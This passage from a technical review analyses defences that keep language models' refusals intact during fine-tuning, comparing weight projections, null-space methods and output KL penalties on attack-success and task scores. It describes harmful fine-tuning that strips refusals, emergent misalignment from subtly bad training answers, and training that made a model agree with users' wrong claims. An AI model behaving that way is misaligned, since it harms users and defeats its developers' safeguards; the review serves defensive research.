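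Much of Safe LoRA's benefit may therefore come from the size of the remaining update rather than its direction. This is an inference from the algebra that Hsu and colleagues do not test. Their results are consistent with it, since projecting every matrix after fine-tuning on PureBad restored the original model's scores almost exactly. The same happened after full fine-tuning on PureBad, where projection reduced the attack success rate from 95.45 to 3.03 per cent and raised MT-Bench from 4.3 to 6.4. The slightly worse results with $\hat C$ are also consistent, because a true projector would leave the retained part of the update at full length.

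Shrinking only a few matrices could also explain why the summaries remained good. On Dialog Summary, 57 of the 64 updates were unchanged, and the task evidently did not depend on the other seven. In the run with 50 per cent harmful data, ROUGE-1 was 49.71 per cent even with 34 matrices projected, compared with 48.24 per cent without projection.

If so, Safe LoRA's useful contribution may be the choice of matrices. But the similarity score has a flaw when computed with $C$. Cosine similarity ignores length, so an update that $C$ shrinks by a factor of 1,000 without changing its direction still scores 1. In the two-direction example, this happens to an update wholly along the second direction, which alignment training barely used. A true projector onto the first direction would reduce that update to zero. Real updates usually spread over several directions, so cases this extreme are unlikely,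 but a high score does not guarantee that an update lies along the main alignment directions.

Hsu and colleagues offer a second measure as evidence that harmful training moves the weights in an unsafe direction. The measure falls as the distance between $\Delta W$ and $C\Delta W$ grows. For Llama-2, it was 0.80 after training on Alpaca, 0.73 after Dialog Summary and 0.45 after PureBad. The distance also grows with the length of the update, so a low value could reflect a longer update rather than an unsafe direction. But length does not obviously explain the ranking, because Alpaca has about 500 times as many examples as PureBad and would normally produce the longer update.

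To test whether the direction of the projection matters, a developer could scale $\Delta W$ to the same norm as $C\Delta W$ in each matrix that Safe LoRA selects, without changing its direction. If refusals and task scores matched Safe LoRA's, the direction of the projection would have contributed nothing. A second control could apply the same shrinkage to seven randomly chosen matrices to test how much the selection matters.

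### AsFT: penalising movement off the alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, argue that editing an update after training can disrupt features that span several layers. They build the restriction into the training loss instead, so that the model can adjust to it as it learns:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\big\|(I-\hat C)\,\Delta W\big\|^2$$

The penalty applies only to the part of the update that Safe LoRA's exact projector would delete, so movement along the alignment directions is not penalized. By default $\lambda$ is 1, and harmfulness and accuracy were fairly stable for values between 0.1 and 10.

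Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. When the model was trained to sort news articles by topic, AsFT reduced the share of unsafe answers from 17.6 to 4.0 per cent and left accuracy at 84.3 per cent. When the model was trained on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, AsFT reduced the share from 56.0 to 14.4 per cent and raised accuracy from 23.8 to 26.0 per cent. Unlike the strong proximal penalty in Lisa, AsFT did not prevent the model from learning mathematics.

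It is less clear that the alignment direction is responsible. The penalty uses the same formula for $\hat C$ as Safe LoRA, so if $V$ were square and full-rank, the penalty would be zero and AsFT would be ordinary fine-tuning. Elsewhere the paper treats the whole difference between the aligned and unaligned models as one direction in the space of all weights. With a projector onto that single direction, the penalty would instead apply to almost all of any update, because almost all of it lies outside that direction.

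In the paper's measurements, the average cosine between harmful updates and the alignment direction was 0.00063. The share of an update's squared length along that direction is the square of the cosine, which here is less than one part in a million. Penalising the rest of the update would therefore be practically the same as applying a proximal L2 penalty to the whole update.

Harmful updates are no closer to perpendicular to the alignment direction than chance would make them. Two independent random directions in a space with $n$ dimensions have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.00024 for a single matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and smaller still for the whole model. Yang and colleagues interpret the small cosine as evidence that harmful updates are unusually close to perpendicular, because they measured 0.0085 for random directions. That measurement is puzzlingly high.

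An ablation compares the normal penalty with one that restricts movement along the alignment direction instead. The normal penalty reduced harmfulness as $\lambda$ increased, while the reversed penalty did not at any strength. This difference may reflect how much of the update each penalty restricts. If only a millionth of the update's squared length lies along the alignment direction, the reversed penalty has almost nothing to restrict. Strong evidence would require a control in which both penalties restrict equally large parts of the update, and Yang and colleagues do not report one.

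The paper's most direct evidence comes from shifting the weights along chosen directions. Llama-2 stayed safe over a distance of 0.129 along the alignment direction but only 0.010 along a direction learned from harmful data. The ratio of the two distances was even larger for Qwen-2 (about 44) and Gemma-2 (about 67). This gap is expected, because the harmful direction came from training the model to misbehave. The comparison does not show that other directions perpendicular to the alignment direction are dangerous. Random directions are nearly all perpendicular to it, and the paper builds on earlier findings that models tolerate moderate random changes in their weights.

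### Keeping updates away from harmful prompts

Two other methods define the protected directions from the model's activations on harmful prompts. They do not need the base model, but they do need the prompts. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, restrict what the update can add to a layer's output. They feed about 300 harmful requests and safe answers through the aligned model, collect the outputs $WX_h$ of each adapted layer, and find the 32 directions that account for most of those outputs. With these directions as the columns of $U$, a fixed matrix multiplies the LoRA correction throughout training:

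$$\Delta W = (I - UU^\top)\,BA$$

This removes whatever the correction would have added along the 32 directions, so the layer's output along them depends only on the original weights and the input, whether or not the input is harmful. The correction can still change the output along other directions, even on harmful prompts.

Li and colleagues compute the trainable matrices' starting values from the new task's data, and subtract the initial correction from the frozen weights so that the model's answers are unchanged when training begins. SaLoRA needed these starting values to learn well. It did worse than ordinary LoRA on a set of commonsense questions when it used LoRA's usual starting values, but with the task-based ones, at rank 16, its average accuracy was 62.9 per cent, against 59.2 for LoRA.

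After fine-tuning on Alpaca at rank 16, the share of unsafe answers was:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0% | 15.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8% | 82.5% | 31.7% |

The training data was harmless, so these runs are closer to capability training than most of the tests in this field. Li and colleagues used separate sets of AdvBench requests to define the protected directions and to test the models, so the table shows that the protection extends to new requests of a similar kind. Mistral became safer than it was before fine-tuning. The researchers suggest this may be because training weakened other features relative to the protected ones.

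Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, restrict which inputs the update responds to. Their method, GuardSpace, collects the input activations $X$ of each layer on harmful prompts. It then finds the null space of $XX^\top$, which contains all the directions perpendicular to every one of those activations. If $P$ projects onto that null space, the correction becomes

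$$\Delta W = BAP, \qquad \Delta W X = BA(PX) = 0$$

The update does not change the layer's output for the sampled activations, however large $B$ and $A$ become. If every trainable layer has this restriction, the first layer's outputs on a sampled prompt stay the same, so the next layer receives the same inputs, and so on through the network. The model's probabilities for the first token of its answer therefore stay the same. Later tokens produce new activations, which $X$ does not include if the developer collected activations only from the prompts.

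The exact guarantee requires a null space to project onto. By default, Zhang and colleagues build the projector from 520 prompts. If each had only ten tokens, they would produce 5,200 activation vectors, more than the 4,096 input dimensions of an attention layer in Llama-2-7B. These vectors could easily span the whole space, leaving no null space. Treating very small eigenvalues of $XX^\top$ as zero would restore some room for learning, but the update would then slightly affect the sampled prompts.

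GuardSpace also initializes its trainable matrices from the components of the original weights that contribute least to the layer's output on harmful prompts. An ablation separates the effect of this initialization from that of the projector, using Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on GSM8K data in which a tenth of the examples were harmful.

| Method | Unsafe answers | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
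| Special starting point only | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Null-space projector only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Both (GuardSpace) | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The projector provides nearly all the safety, and the starting point mostly improves accuracy. The projector did not reduce accuracy, which is encouraging for the aim of preserving refusals without blocking new skills. The safety benefit also held as the share of harmful training examples rose to 20 per cent, where 2.4 per cent of answers were unsafe with GuardSpace and 60 per cent with LoRA. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, fine-tuning lowered the GSM8K score from 77.2 per cent to 70.2 with GuardSpace and 69.8 with LoRA.

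The method needs enough prompts to work: the share of unsafe answers was 24.8 per cent with 120 prompts, but levelled off at 4 to 6 per cent above about 220. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the source of the prompts made little difference. Adding prompts on any subject shrinks the null space and so restricts the update more. Testing a projector built from the same number of harmless prompts would show whether the safety comes from preserving the model's responses to harmful requests or from limiting the update in general.

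### Attenuating and merging

CSULoRA, like Safe LoRA, starts from the alignment matrix and edits an update after training. It avoids the full-rank problem by keeping only the strongest directions of $V$, enough to account for 95 per cent of its squared length. It also considers both sides of the matrix. The projector $P_L$ selects the main output directions of $V$, and $P_R$ selects its main input directions, the ones to which alignment training most changed the layer's response. Together they divide an update into four blocks:

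- $P_L\,\Delta W\,P_R$, inside both sets of directions
- $P_L\,\Delta W\,(I-P_R)$, inside the output directions only
- $(I-P_L)\,\Delta W\,P_R$, inside the input directions only
- $(I-P_L)\,\Delta W\,(I-P_R)$, outside both

CSULoRA leaves the first block unchanged. It multiplies each of the others by

$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1+E_b/E_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad E_{\text{ref}} = E_{LR} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}$$

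where $E_b$ is the squared length of the block, $E_{LR}$ is that of the first block and $E_{\text{total}}$ is that of the whole update. This is the exact solution to a problem that balances staying close to the original update against reducing the last three blocks. Finally, the method finds the closest matrix with LoRA's original rank, so the edited update takes no more storage.

Suppose the first block holds 10 per cent of the squared length, the second and third hold 20 per cent each, and the fourth holds 50 per cent. Then $E_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.15 of the total. CSULoRA multiplies the second and third blocks by 0.43 and the fourth by 0.23, which reduces the whole update to about 45 per cent of its original length. No block can shrink to less than about 5 per cent of its original length, because $E_b/E_{\text{ref}}$ cannot exceed 20.

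Like CSULoRA, Safe LoRA with the fast matrix $C$ attenuates directions instead of deleting them, although Marchenko Breneur and colleagues present CSULoRA's soft attenuation as an alternative to Safe LoRA's hard projection. The more important difference is that CSULoRA keeps the part of the update along the main alignment directions at full size, while $C$ usually shrinks that part too.

The method was tested on models trained to follow detailed formatting instructions. The training data contained 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. The utility score is the average accuracy on IFEval, which tests how well models follow such instructions.

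| Model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | CSULoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Attack success rate | 2.69% | 60.58% | 1.73% |
| | Utility | 73.57% | 82.96% | 79.20% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | Attack success rate | 2.50% | 48.85% | 1.35% |
| | Utility | 76.50% | 84.42% | 85.78% |

With CSULoRA, Llama kept 60 per cent of the improvement from fine-tuning, and Gemma kept all of it. The same researchers found that Safe LoRA worked well on Gemma but not at all on Llama, so CSULoRA looks more consistent, at least on two small models with one random seed. They did not compare CSULoRA with scaling the whole update down by a constant. The worked example shows that CSULoRA can shorten an update considerably, so it needs this control as much as Safe LoRA does.

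Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, keep Safe LoRA's similarity test but not its projection. They first train a second LoRA correction, $\Delta W_s$, on up to 2,500 public safety examples. If the fine-tuned correction $\Delta W_f$ scores below the threshold in some layer, they replace it with a mixture:

$$\Delta W_{\text{merge}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_f + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s$$

For example, with $\alpha = 0.7$, the merged layer keeps 70 per cent of the new task's correction and adds 30 per cent of the safety correction. The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, about twice the 0.35 in Safe LoRA's experiments, and produced about 30 merged layers per model.

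After GSM8K training, SafeMERGE reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of unsafe answers on DirectHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, from 28.3 to 8.8 per cent. Accuracy was 78.5 per cent, compared with 78.2 before merging. The original model's unsafe rate was 11.3 per cent, so SafeMERGE made the model safer than it was before fine-tuning. A weight anchor that only limits movement from $\theta^*$ would not normally do that. The extra safety probably comes from the second correction, which adds new safety training in a form that can be reused for many tasks.

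SafeMERGE provides some evidence that selecting layers by direction, using the cosine similarity score, works better than selecting them by size. When Djuhera and colleagues instead used the distance between the original and projected updates, DirectHarm rose to 17.4 per cent and GSM8K accuracy fell to 42.1 per cent. That accuracy is more than 30 points below the original model's 73.8 per cent, so this version seems to have harmed the model in some way beyond choosing less suitable layers.

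They also describe a low score as a sign that an update is perpendicular or opposed to the alignment directions. A low score can indicate a perpendicular update but not an opposed one, because an update and its exact opposite always get the same score. Changing the sign of $\Delta W$ also changes the sign of $C\Delta W$, which leaves the cosine unchanged. The cosine is also never negative.

### Where "toward" and "away" conflict

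Safe LoRA, AsFT and CSULoRA favour updates along the alignment matrix, while SaLoRA and GuardSpace keep updates away from the model's activations on harmful prompts. These two rules conflict only if they restrict the same side of a weight matrix and their directions overlap.

| Method | Restricts a layer's | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA, AsFT | Outputs | Directions that alignment training changed |
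| SaLoRA | Outputs | Directions outside the main outputs on harmful prompts |
| GuardSpace | Inputs | Directions absent from harmful prompts |
| CSULoRA | Outputs and inputs | Directions that alignment training changed most |

Safe LoRA and SaLoRA can conflict because both restrict the output directions of an update. Suppose alignment training produced refusals by adding a signal along one output direction of a layer, and the layer's output on harmful prompts lies mostly along that direction. Safe LoRA then keeps only the part of an update along that direction, which SaLoRA deletes, so using both would leave no update. If the directions Safe LoRA keeps do not overlap with those SaLoRA deletes, the part Safe LoRA keeps also satisfies SaLoRA.

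GuardSpace can be compatible with Safe LoRA because it restricts which inputs an update responds to. An update can ignore the activations of harmful prompts and still produce outputs along the alignment matrix's output directions. But GuardSpace may conflict with how CSULoRA treats inputs. Alignment training probably changed a layer's response to harmful requests more than its response to most others. If so, $P_R$ preserves updates that respond to harmful requests, which GuardSpace removes.

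The earlier model with two weights illustrates the conflict. It has two inputs and one output, so only the restriction on inputs matters. Suppose the base model had weights $(0,0)$ and alignment training moved them to $(0,4)$, so that $V = (0,4)$. Keeping only movement along $V$ deletes the useful update A, $(4,0)$, and preserves the harmful update B, $(0,-4)$. The null-space projector for the harmful prompt $(0,1)$ instead deletes B and preserves A.

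The null-space projector also works when prompts share weights. If the harmful prompt is $(-0.5,1)$, the projector turns A into $(3.2,1.6)$. The probability of solving the maths problem rises to 0.96, and the probability of refusing stays at exactly 0.98. The refusal probability is unchanged for moves of any length, whereas a Fisher estimate is accurate only for small ones. The projector also avoids EWC's weakness with confident refusals, because it depends on the activations and not on how certain the answer is. However, it protects only requests whose activations resemble those of the sampled prompts.

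The example makes the alignment matrix look less useful than it may be in a real model, where $V$ has many directions and much of what it contains is general skill at following instructions, which a new task can use. Ordinary fine-tuning also seems not to move straight back toward the base model, judging by the near-zero cosines that Yang and colleagues measured. Methods that favour $V$ can therefore work in practice without identifying the directions that refusals depend on. They may just restrain most of the update and leave enough for the task.

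Direct comparisons between the two approaches give mixed results. For developers without access to a base model, Yang and colleagues also tried a version of AsFT that learns directions from harmful data and steers training away from them. On news classification, averaged over five dataset sizes, 9.0 per cent of this version's answers were unsafe, against 3.2 per cent for standard AsFT, which uses the alignment matrix, and 14.8 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. On GSM8K, however, 3.6 per cent of GuardSpace's answers were unsafe, against 14.4 per cent for standard AsFT. Neither comparison matched the methods for the size of the final update, so the differences may reflect how strongly each method restrained the model as well as the directions it used.

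## How weight anchors compare with output penalties in experiments

Experiments that compare a weight anchor with an output penalty usually vary both what the method restrains (the weights, hidden activations or output probabilities) and the prompts it uses to compute the restraint. A method that uses harmful requests has an obvious advantage over one that uses only mathematics problems, whatever it restrains.

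### Refusals after training on harmless data

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested EWC alongside several other continual learning methods. They safety-trained Llama-2-7B themselves on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that look dangerous. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the aligned model on one of three harmless tasks, which were solving mathematics problems (GSM8K), classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST2) and programming in Python. They averaged the attack success rate over three public sets of harmful requests, using the moderation model Llama-Guard-3-8B to judge the responses.

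Besides EWC, three of the methods matter here:

- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises the squared difference between the current and the aligned model's last hidden states, the vectors from which the final layer computes its token scores. It uses only the new task's data.
- Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores safety prompts together with the logits that the aligned model gave for them. Throughout fine-tuning, it penalises the squared difference between the current logits and the stored ones.
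- A-GEM also stores safety examples, but it edits the update. At every step it computes the gradient of the loss on those examples, $g_{\text{safe}}$. If that gradient conflicts with the new task's gradient $g$, meaning that their inner product is negative, it replaces $g$ with

$$g - \frac{g^\top g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

If the new task's gradient in the two-weight model is $(-3, 1)$ and the safety gradient is $(0,-1)$, the plain step would raise $w_1$ and lower $w_2$, which weakens refusals. The formula changes the task gradient to $(-3,0)$, so the step still raises $w_1$ but leaves $w_2$ unchanged.

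Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the score on the new task.

| Method | Restrains | Prompts used | GSM8K | SST2 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Nothing | None | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
| EWC | Weights | Safety, before training | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |
| LwF | Hidden states | New task | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
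| DER | Logits | Safety, throughout | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |
| A-GEM | Updates to the weights | Safety, throughout | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |

EWC performed poorly. On GSM8K it prevented only a third of the unsafe answers, and on code it prevented four fifths of them but reduced the model's score by more than half. If $\lambda$ was the same for all three tasks, it was probably too low for mathematics and too high for code. Alssum and colleagues report neither its value nor how they chose it. Since good values of $\lambda$ differ by orders of magnitude between projects, the row shows results for EWC at one unknown strength, which may be far from the best one.

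The table also doesn't show that restraining outputs works better than restraining weights. A-GEM counts as a weight anchor here because it projects updates and never compares the model's outputs with the reference model's. It did about as well as DER on refusals and slightly better on the new tasks. A-GEM and DER both keep 250 to 500 safety examples and use them throughout fine-tuning, whereas EWC uses its safety data once, at $\theta^*$, and reduces it to one number per weight.

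DER's success may also come partly from its use of logits. None of these methods is a plain KL penalty, and squared error on logits behaves differently from KL when the model is confident. In the two-weight model, lowering a refusal's logit by 1 adds the same DER penalty whether the refusal probability was 0.98 or 0.6, while the KL divergence is 0.017 in the first case and about 0.12 in the second. DER therefore protects confident refusals as strongly as less confident ones, which neither KL nor a Fisher estimate does.

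Comparing LwF with DER comes closest in the study to testing the effect of the prompts alone. LwF matches the last hidden state and DER matches the logits, which the final layer computes by multiplying that hidden state by a matrix, so the two methods restrain nearly the same quantity on different prompts. On harmless data, the choice of prompts mattered less than one might expect. Matching hidden states on GSM8K problems kept most refusals intact, even though none of those problems calls for a refusal. This result is more encouraging for penalties on training prompts than the old InstructGPT experiment, but LwF also had the lowest GSM8K score in the table and may have kept the refusals partly by learning less.

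### Harmful examples in the training data

The prompts mattered much more once Alssum and colleagues replaced part of the GSM8K data with harmful examples. With 20 per cent harmful examples, the attack success rate was 55.6 per cent for LwF and 3.5 per cent for DER. With 30 per cent, the rates were 59.9 and 4.8 per cent. LwF probably did worse because it has no examples of refusal. It applies its penalty to the same harmful answers that the task loss trains the model to imitate, while DER separately trains the model to refuse.

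LwF appears to stay safe when only 10 per cent of the data is harmful, but that result is doubtful. Its attack success rates on the three tasks are 2.7, 2.1 and 4.3 per cent, the same as with no harmful data, and its GSM8K and SST2 scores are also unchanged. Separate training runs would rarely agree so closely, so the figures may contain a copying error, and LwF may start to fail well below 20 per cent.

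Alssum and colleagues tested Safe LoRA only with 10 per cent harmful data, and did not test EWC there at all.

| Method | GSM8K | SST2 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.7% / 22.4% | 78.3% / 94.5% | 86.9% / 20.1% |
| Safe LoRA | 24.4% / 23.0% | 72.4% / 94.7% | 35.5% / 18.3% |
| Lisa | 1.8% / 20.0% | 6.6% / 95.1% | 1.2% / 17.1% |
| A-GEM | 16.6% / 20.6% | 15.0% / 94.6% | 6.8% / 17.7% |
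| DER | 2.3% / 20.8% | 5.9% / 94.3% | 1.7% / 19.5% |

Safe LoRA hardly improved safety on SST2. Its GSM8K and SST2 scores stayed at the level of plain fine-tuning, which suggests the threshold selected too few matrices, but the paper does not give the threshold. Lisa, which puts a proximal penalty on the weights and regularly returns to safety data, was about as safe as DER. Here again, the methods that did well keep safety examples in the training run.

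A-GEM performed worse than DER on this data. It blocks steps that would raise the safety loss, but only to first order and only on the examples in the current batch, so some steps still damage safety, and nothing in the method repairs that damage. DER's penalty, by contrast, grows as the logits drift and pulls them back.

Replaying safety prompts also made models refuse more harmless requests. On three sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the DER model refused between 8.9 and 16.1 per cent and the Lisa model between 8.5 and 23.5 per cent, depending on the task, compared with about 1 per cent after plain fine-tuning. DER's store contains only harmful requests with refusals, so nothing in it trains the model to keep answering borderline questions. Adding some of the harmless lookalikes from the original safety training might fix this, but Alssum and colleagues did not try it. When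 they cut the store from 250 safety prompts to 50, DER's attack success rate on GSM8K rose only from 2.3 to 3.5 per cent.

### KL against Safe LoRA at equal learning

A comparison at one setting per method cannot show whether one method restrains the model more selectively than another or only more strongly. Kaczér and colleagues varied the strength of each method in their study of emergent misalignment, and the first version of their paper, from August 2025, includes Safe LoRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 subtly bad answers in one of four fields, then measured the share of misaligned answers in that field and on 24 general questions. A good method prevents the broad misalignment but still lets the model learn the narrow behaviour, which stands in for whatever a customer wants to teach.

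Their KL penalty compares the current and original models on the training examples themselves. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it let the model learn about as much of the narrow behaviour as Safe LoRA did with a threshold of 0.3 (0.4 for code):

| Training data | No restraint: in field / general | KL: in field / general | Safe LoRA: in field / general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 51.6% / 4.0% | 25.7% / 0.4% | 26.6% / 1.0% |
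| Legal advice | 22.7% / 25.3% | 8.7% / 2.2% | 9.6% / 19.7% |
| Medical advice | 51.7% / 19.8% | 35.8% / 1.6% | 33.1% / 5.8% |
| Security advice | 16.8% / 26.3% | 6.6% / 2.0% | 5.6% / 15.6% |

When the models had learned about equally well, those trained with KL showed between a tenth and two fifths as much broad misalignment as those trained with the weight projection. Each figure comes from a single run judged by a small language model, but the direction is the same in all four fields. A difference in strength does not explain the gap, so this is the best available evidence that an output penalty can be more selective than a weight projection. The later version of the paper reports that KL also worked on the 32-billion-parameter model, where it cut general misalignment after legal training from 40.8 to 5.8 per cent.

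On legal and security data, Safe LoRA reduced the narrow behaviour more than the broad misalignment. For legal advice, the narrow rate fell by 58 per cent and the general rate by 22 per cent. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* proposes that the broad change needs less movement in the weights. If that is right, and Safe LoRA's fast matrix mostly shrinks the updates it selects, the smaller updates would retain more of the broad change than of the narrow one. This is at most a partial explanation, because the code and medical results go the other way.

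Kaczér and colleagues' KL penalty protected the model's answers to the general questions, even though they did not compute KL on any of those questions. This does not mean that a KL penalty on mathematics problems would protect refusals equally well. The training answers in this experiment were misaligned, so penalising departures from the original model on those answers directly opposed the behaviour that was spreading, whereas correct solutions to mathematics problems contain no such behaviour to oppose.

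Adding harmless examples worked better still. When Kaczér and colleagues mixed in general instructions with good answers, equal to 5 per cent of the training data, general misalignment fell to between 0.6 and 4.4 per cent and the model learned the narrow behaviour almost in full. With the KL penalty, the model learned that much only at $\lambda = 0.03$ or below, where general misalignment was still 19.4 per cent for legal advice and 10.3 per cent for medical advice. The added examples sometimes made answers less coherent. After security training, the share of incoherent general answers rose from 19.4 to 26.1 per cent. In the later version of the paper, the original model wrote the harmless answers, which reduced the share to 16.7 per cent with nearly the same effect on misalignment.

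LwF did very well on harmless data. The L2 penalty on activations is similar and is also computed on the training data, but it had almost no effect in this study, probably because it was too weak to influence training. Kaczér and colleagues varied its coefficient from 0.01 to 1, and neither narrow nor broad misalignment changed at any value.

### Holding the prompts fixed

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, gave most of their methods the same alignment examples, so the methods differed mainly in how they used those examples. In one experiment they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and allowed each method about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. They plotted how well the model learned the medical behaviour against how well it stayed aligned on general questions, for a range of strengths.

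Mixing the 300 examples into the training data did not preserve alignment. Giving them more weight did, but it worsened performance on the medical task. A KL penalty computed on the same examples gave a clearly better trade-off between alignment and medical performance. Only direct preference optimisation on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers matched it. Safe LoRA, which uses none of the examples, did worse.

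In the second experiment, the researchers taught Gemma-2b-it to find greatest common divisors. Some training prompts asked the model to confirm a proposed answer that was always right, so the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. The alignment examples showed the assistant correcting false claims about capital cities. A KL penalty on these examples did well again, and so did a penalty on changes in the model's hidden representations. Gradient projection, which makes every task update perpendicular to the gradient on the alignment examples, did best. It is almost the same as A-GEM, but it also removes the shared component when the two gradients agree. The confidence intervals were wide even with six training runs per method, so the order of the leading methods is uncertain.

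Safe LoRA did so poorly in that experiment that the researchers left it off the plot. Azarbal and colleagues suspect that the difference between the aligned and base models captures refusal but not the habit of disagreeing with users, which alignment training may weaken. If they are right, a weight anchor built from the alignment matrix can protect only the behaviors that alignment training added.

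The success of gradient projection and the A-GEM results narrow the case against weight anchors. The methods that have done badly in these comparisons, EWC and Safe LoRA, use safety prompts only before training or not at all. Methods that use safety prompts at every step to restrain updates have been competitive with output penalties, except when the training data included harmful examples. These comparisons lack a test of KL on a set of safety prompts against EWC with Fisher information from the same prompts, with several strengths of each. Alssum and colleagues had no KL penalty, and neither of the other two groups tested EWC.

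The choice of alignment prompts also has a large effect. About 300 examples failed in Azarbal and colleagues' mixture, but Kaczér and colleagues prevented most of the misalignment with only about 270 (5 per cent of 5,400), so the number of examples cannot explain the difference. Kaczér and colleagues drew their examples from a collection that covers many subjects, and Azarbal and colleagues got better results when they switched to a more varied set. In the greatest common divisor experiment, only alignment examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers to such problems.

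Azarbal and colleagues reproduced this in a small experiment. They trained a model to assign colours to points according to a trigger word, then retrained it with the colours reversed for words naming positive emotions. Accuracy on all other kinds of word fell to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category usually restored accuracy on that word but little else. Adding five words from a category helped with other categories too, but accuracy recovered slowly on words for negative emotions, which are close in meaning to the words with reversed colours. For refusals, this suggests that safety prompts resembling the new task are the most worth including.

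### Which distance predicts forgetting

The comparisons so far test methods that limit how much a model changes. Other evidence comes from training many models without such limits and checking which measure of change best tracks the loss of old skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. They used either supervised fine-tuning or RL that rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. They defined forgetting as the fall in scores on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding.

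At equal performance on the new task, RL caused much less forgetting. The best predictor of forgetting was KL(reference‖new), measured on the new task's prompts. A quadratic curve in this KL explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models ($R^2 = 0.71$) and 96 per cent in a small image classifier. Neither the size of the change in the weights, nor the sparsity of the updates, nor the rank of the gradients tracked forgetting consistently.

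The researchers then tested the relationship by controlling which labels the image classifier was trained on. The classifier had to label digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so there were many correct ways to label the data. When the researchers chose the labels that required the smallest KL divergence from the original network, supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than RL. The type of training thus seems to affect forgetting mainly through how far it moves the outputs. RL moves them less because it learns from answers that the model already gives with some frequency.

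This evidence supports output penalties over a proximal L2 penalty, which limits how far the weights move, a distance that predicts forgetting poorly. It is weaker evidence against EWC, which Shenfeld and colleagues describe as an approximation to minimising KL.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relationship in a similar comparison of RL and supervised fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL and the drop on other tasks across all its models, methods and datasets. A straight line would account for about 27 per cent of the variation, and a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. This correlation is not directly comparable with the earlier figure, which came from a curve and a less mixed set of runs. Still, it is too weak for a developer to rely on KL on the new task to measure what the model has lost.

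Neither project provides direct evidence about refusals. Drift in the outputs may cause a model both to forget how to answer factual questions and to stop refusing harmful ones, but the experiments with random noise in the weights showed that a model can lose its refusals while keeping almost all of its general skill.

### What the KL penalty prevents the model from learning

The selectivity of KL has a drawback, which Kaczér and colleagues measured with a task they call OpSwap. The model simplifies arithmetic expressions whose operators have swapped meanings. At the first level of difficulty, a plus sign means multiplication and vice versa. The original model gives the required answers almost zero probability, so the KL penalty on them is very large.

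| Method | Normal operators | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 37.0% | 30.0% | 34.3% | 37.7% |
| KL, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 48.2% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Safe LoRA | 40.1% | 28.6% | 34.8% | 32.0% |
| 5% harmless examples | 36.2% | 29.4% | 36.7% | 37.0% |

With KL, the model learned nothing new at any level, while Safe LoRA barely interfered. But OpSwap is an artificial extreme, because it contradicts what the model already predicts with high confidence. The researchers also trained on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that the original model could not handle. The model scored 44.6 per cent with KL and 41.6 per cent without it. The penalty seems to block training that reverses confident predictions more than training that adds new knowledge.

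In RL, the KL penalty's effect on accuracy depended heavily on its coefficient, $\beta$. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 GSM8K problems with GRPO, the algorithm that DAPO modifies. Without the penalty, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 66.3 to 90.7 per cent. It reached 87.7 per cent with $\beta = 0.1$ and 78.3 per cent with $\beta = 0.3$, but fell to 61.3 per cent with $\beta = 1$. Accuracy reached 91.3 per cent when the researchers mixed in 5 per cent of harmless examples. They did not measure the alignment of these models, so the experiment doesn't show whether either method preserved it.

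Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, try to reduce the cost by varying the penalty during training. A separate classifier or a language-model judge assigns each batch a risk score $s_t$ between 0 and 1, which sets the balance between the task loss and the KL penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = (1-\beta_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s_t$$

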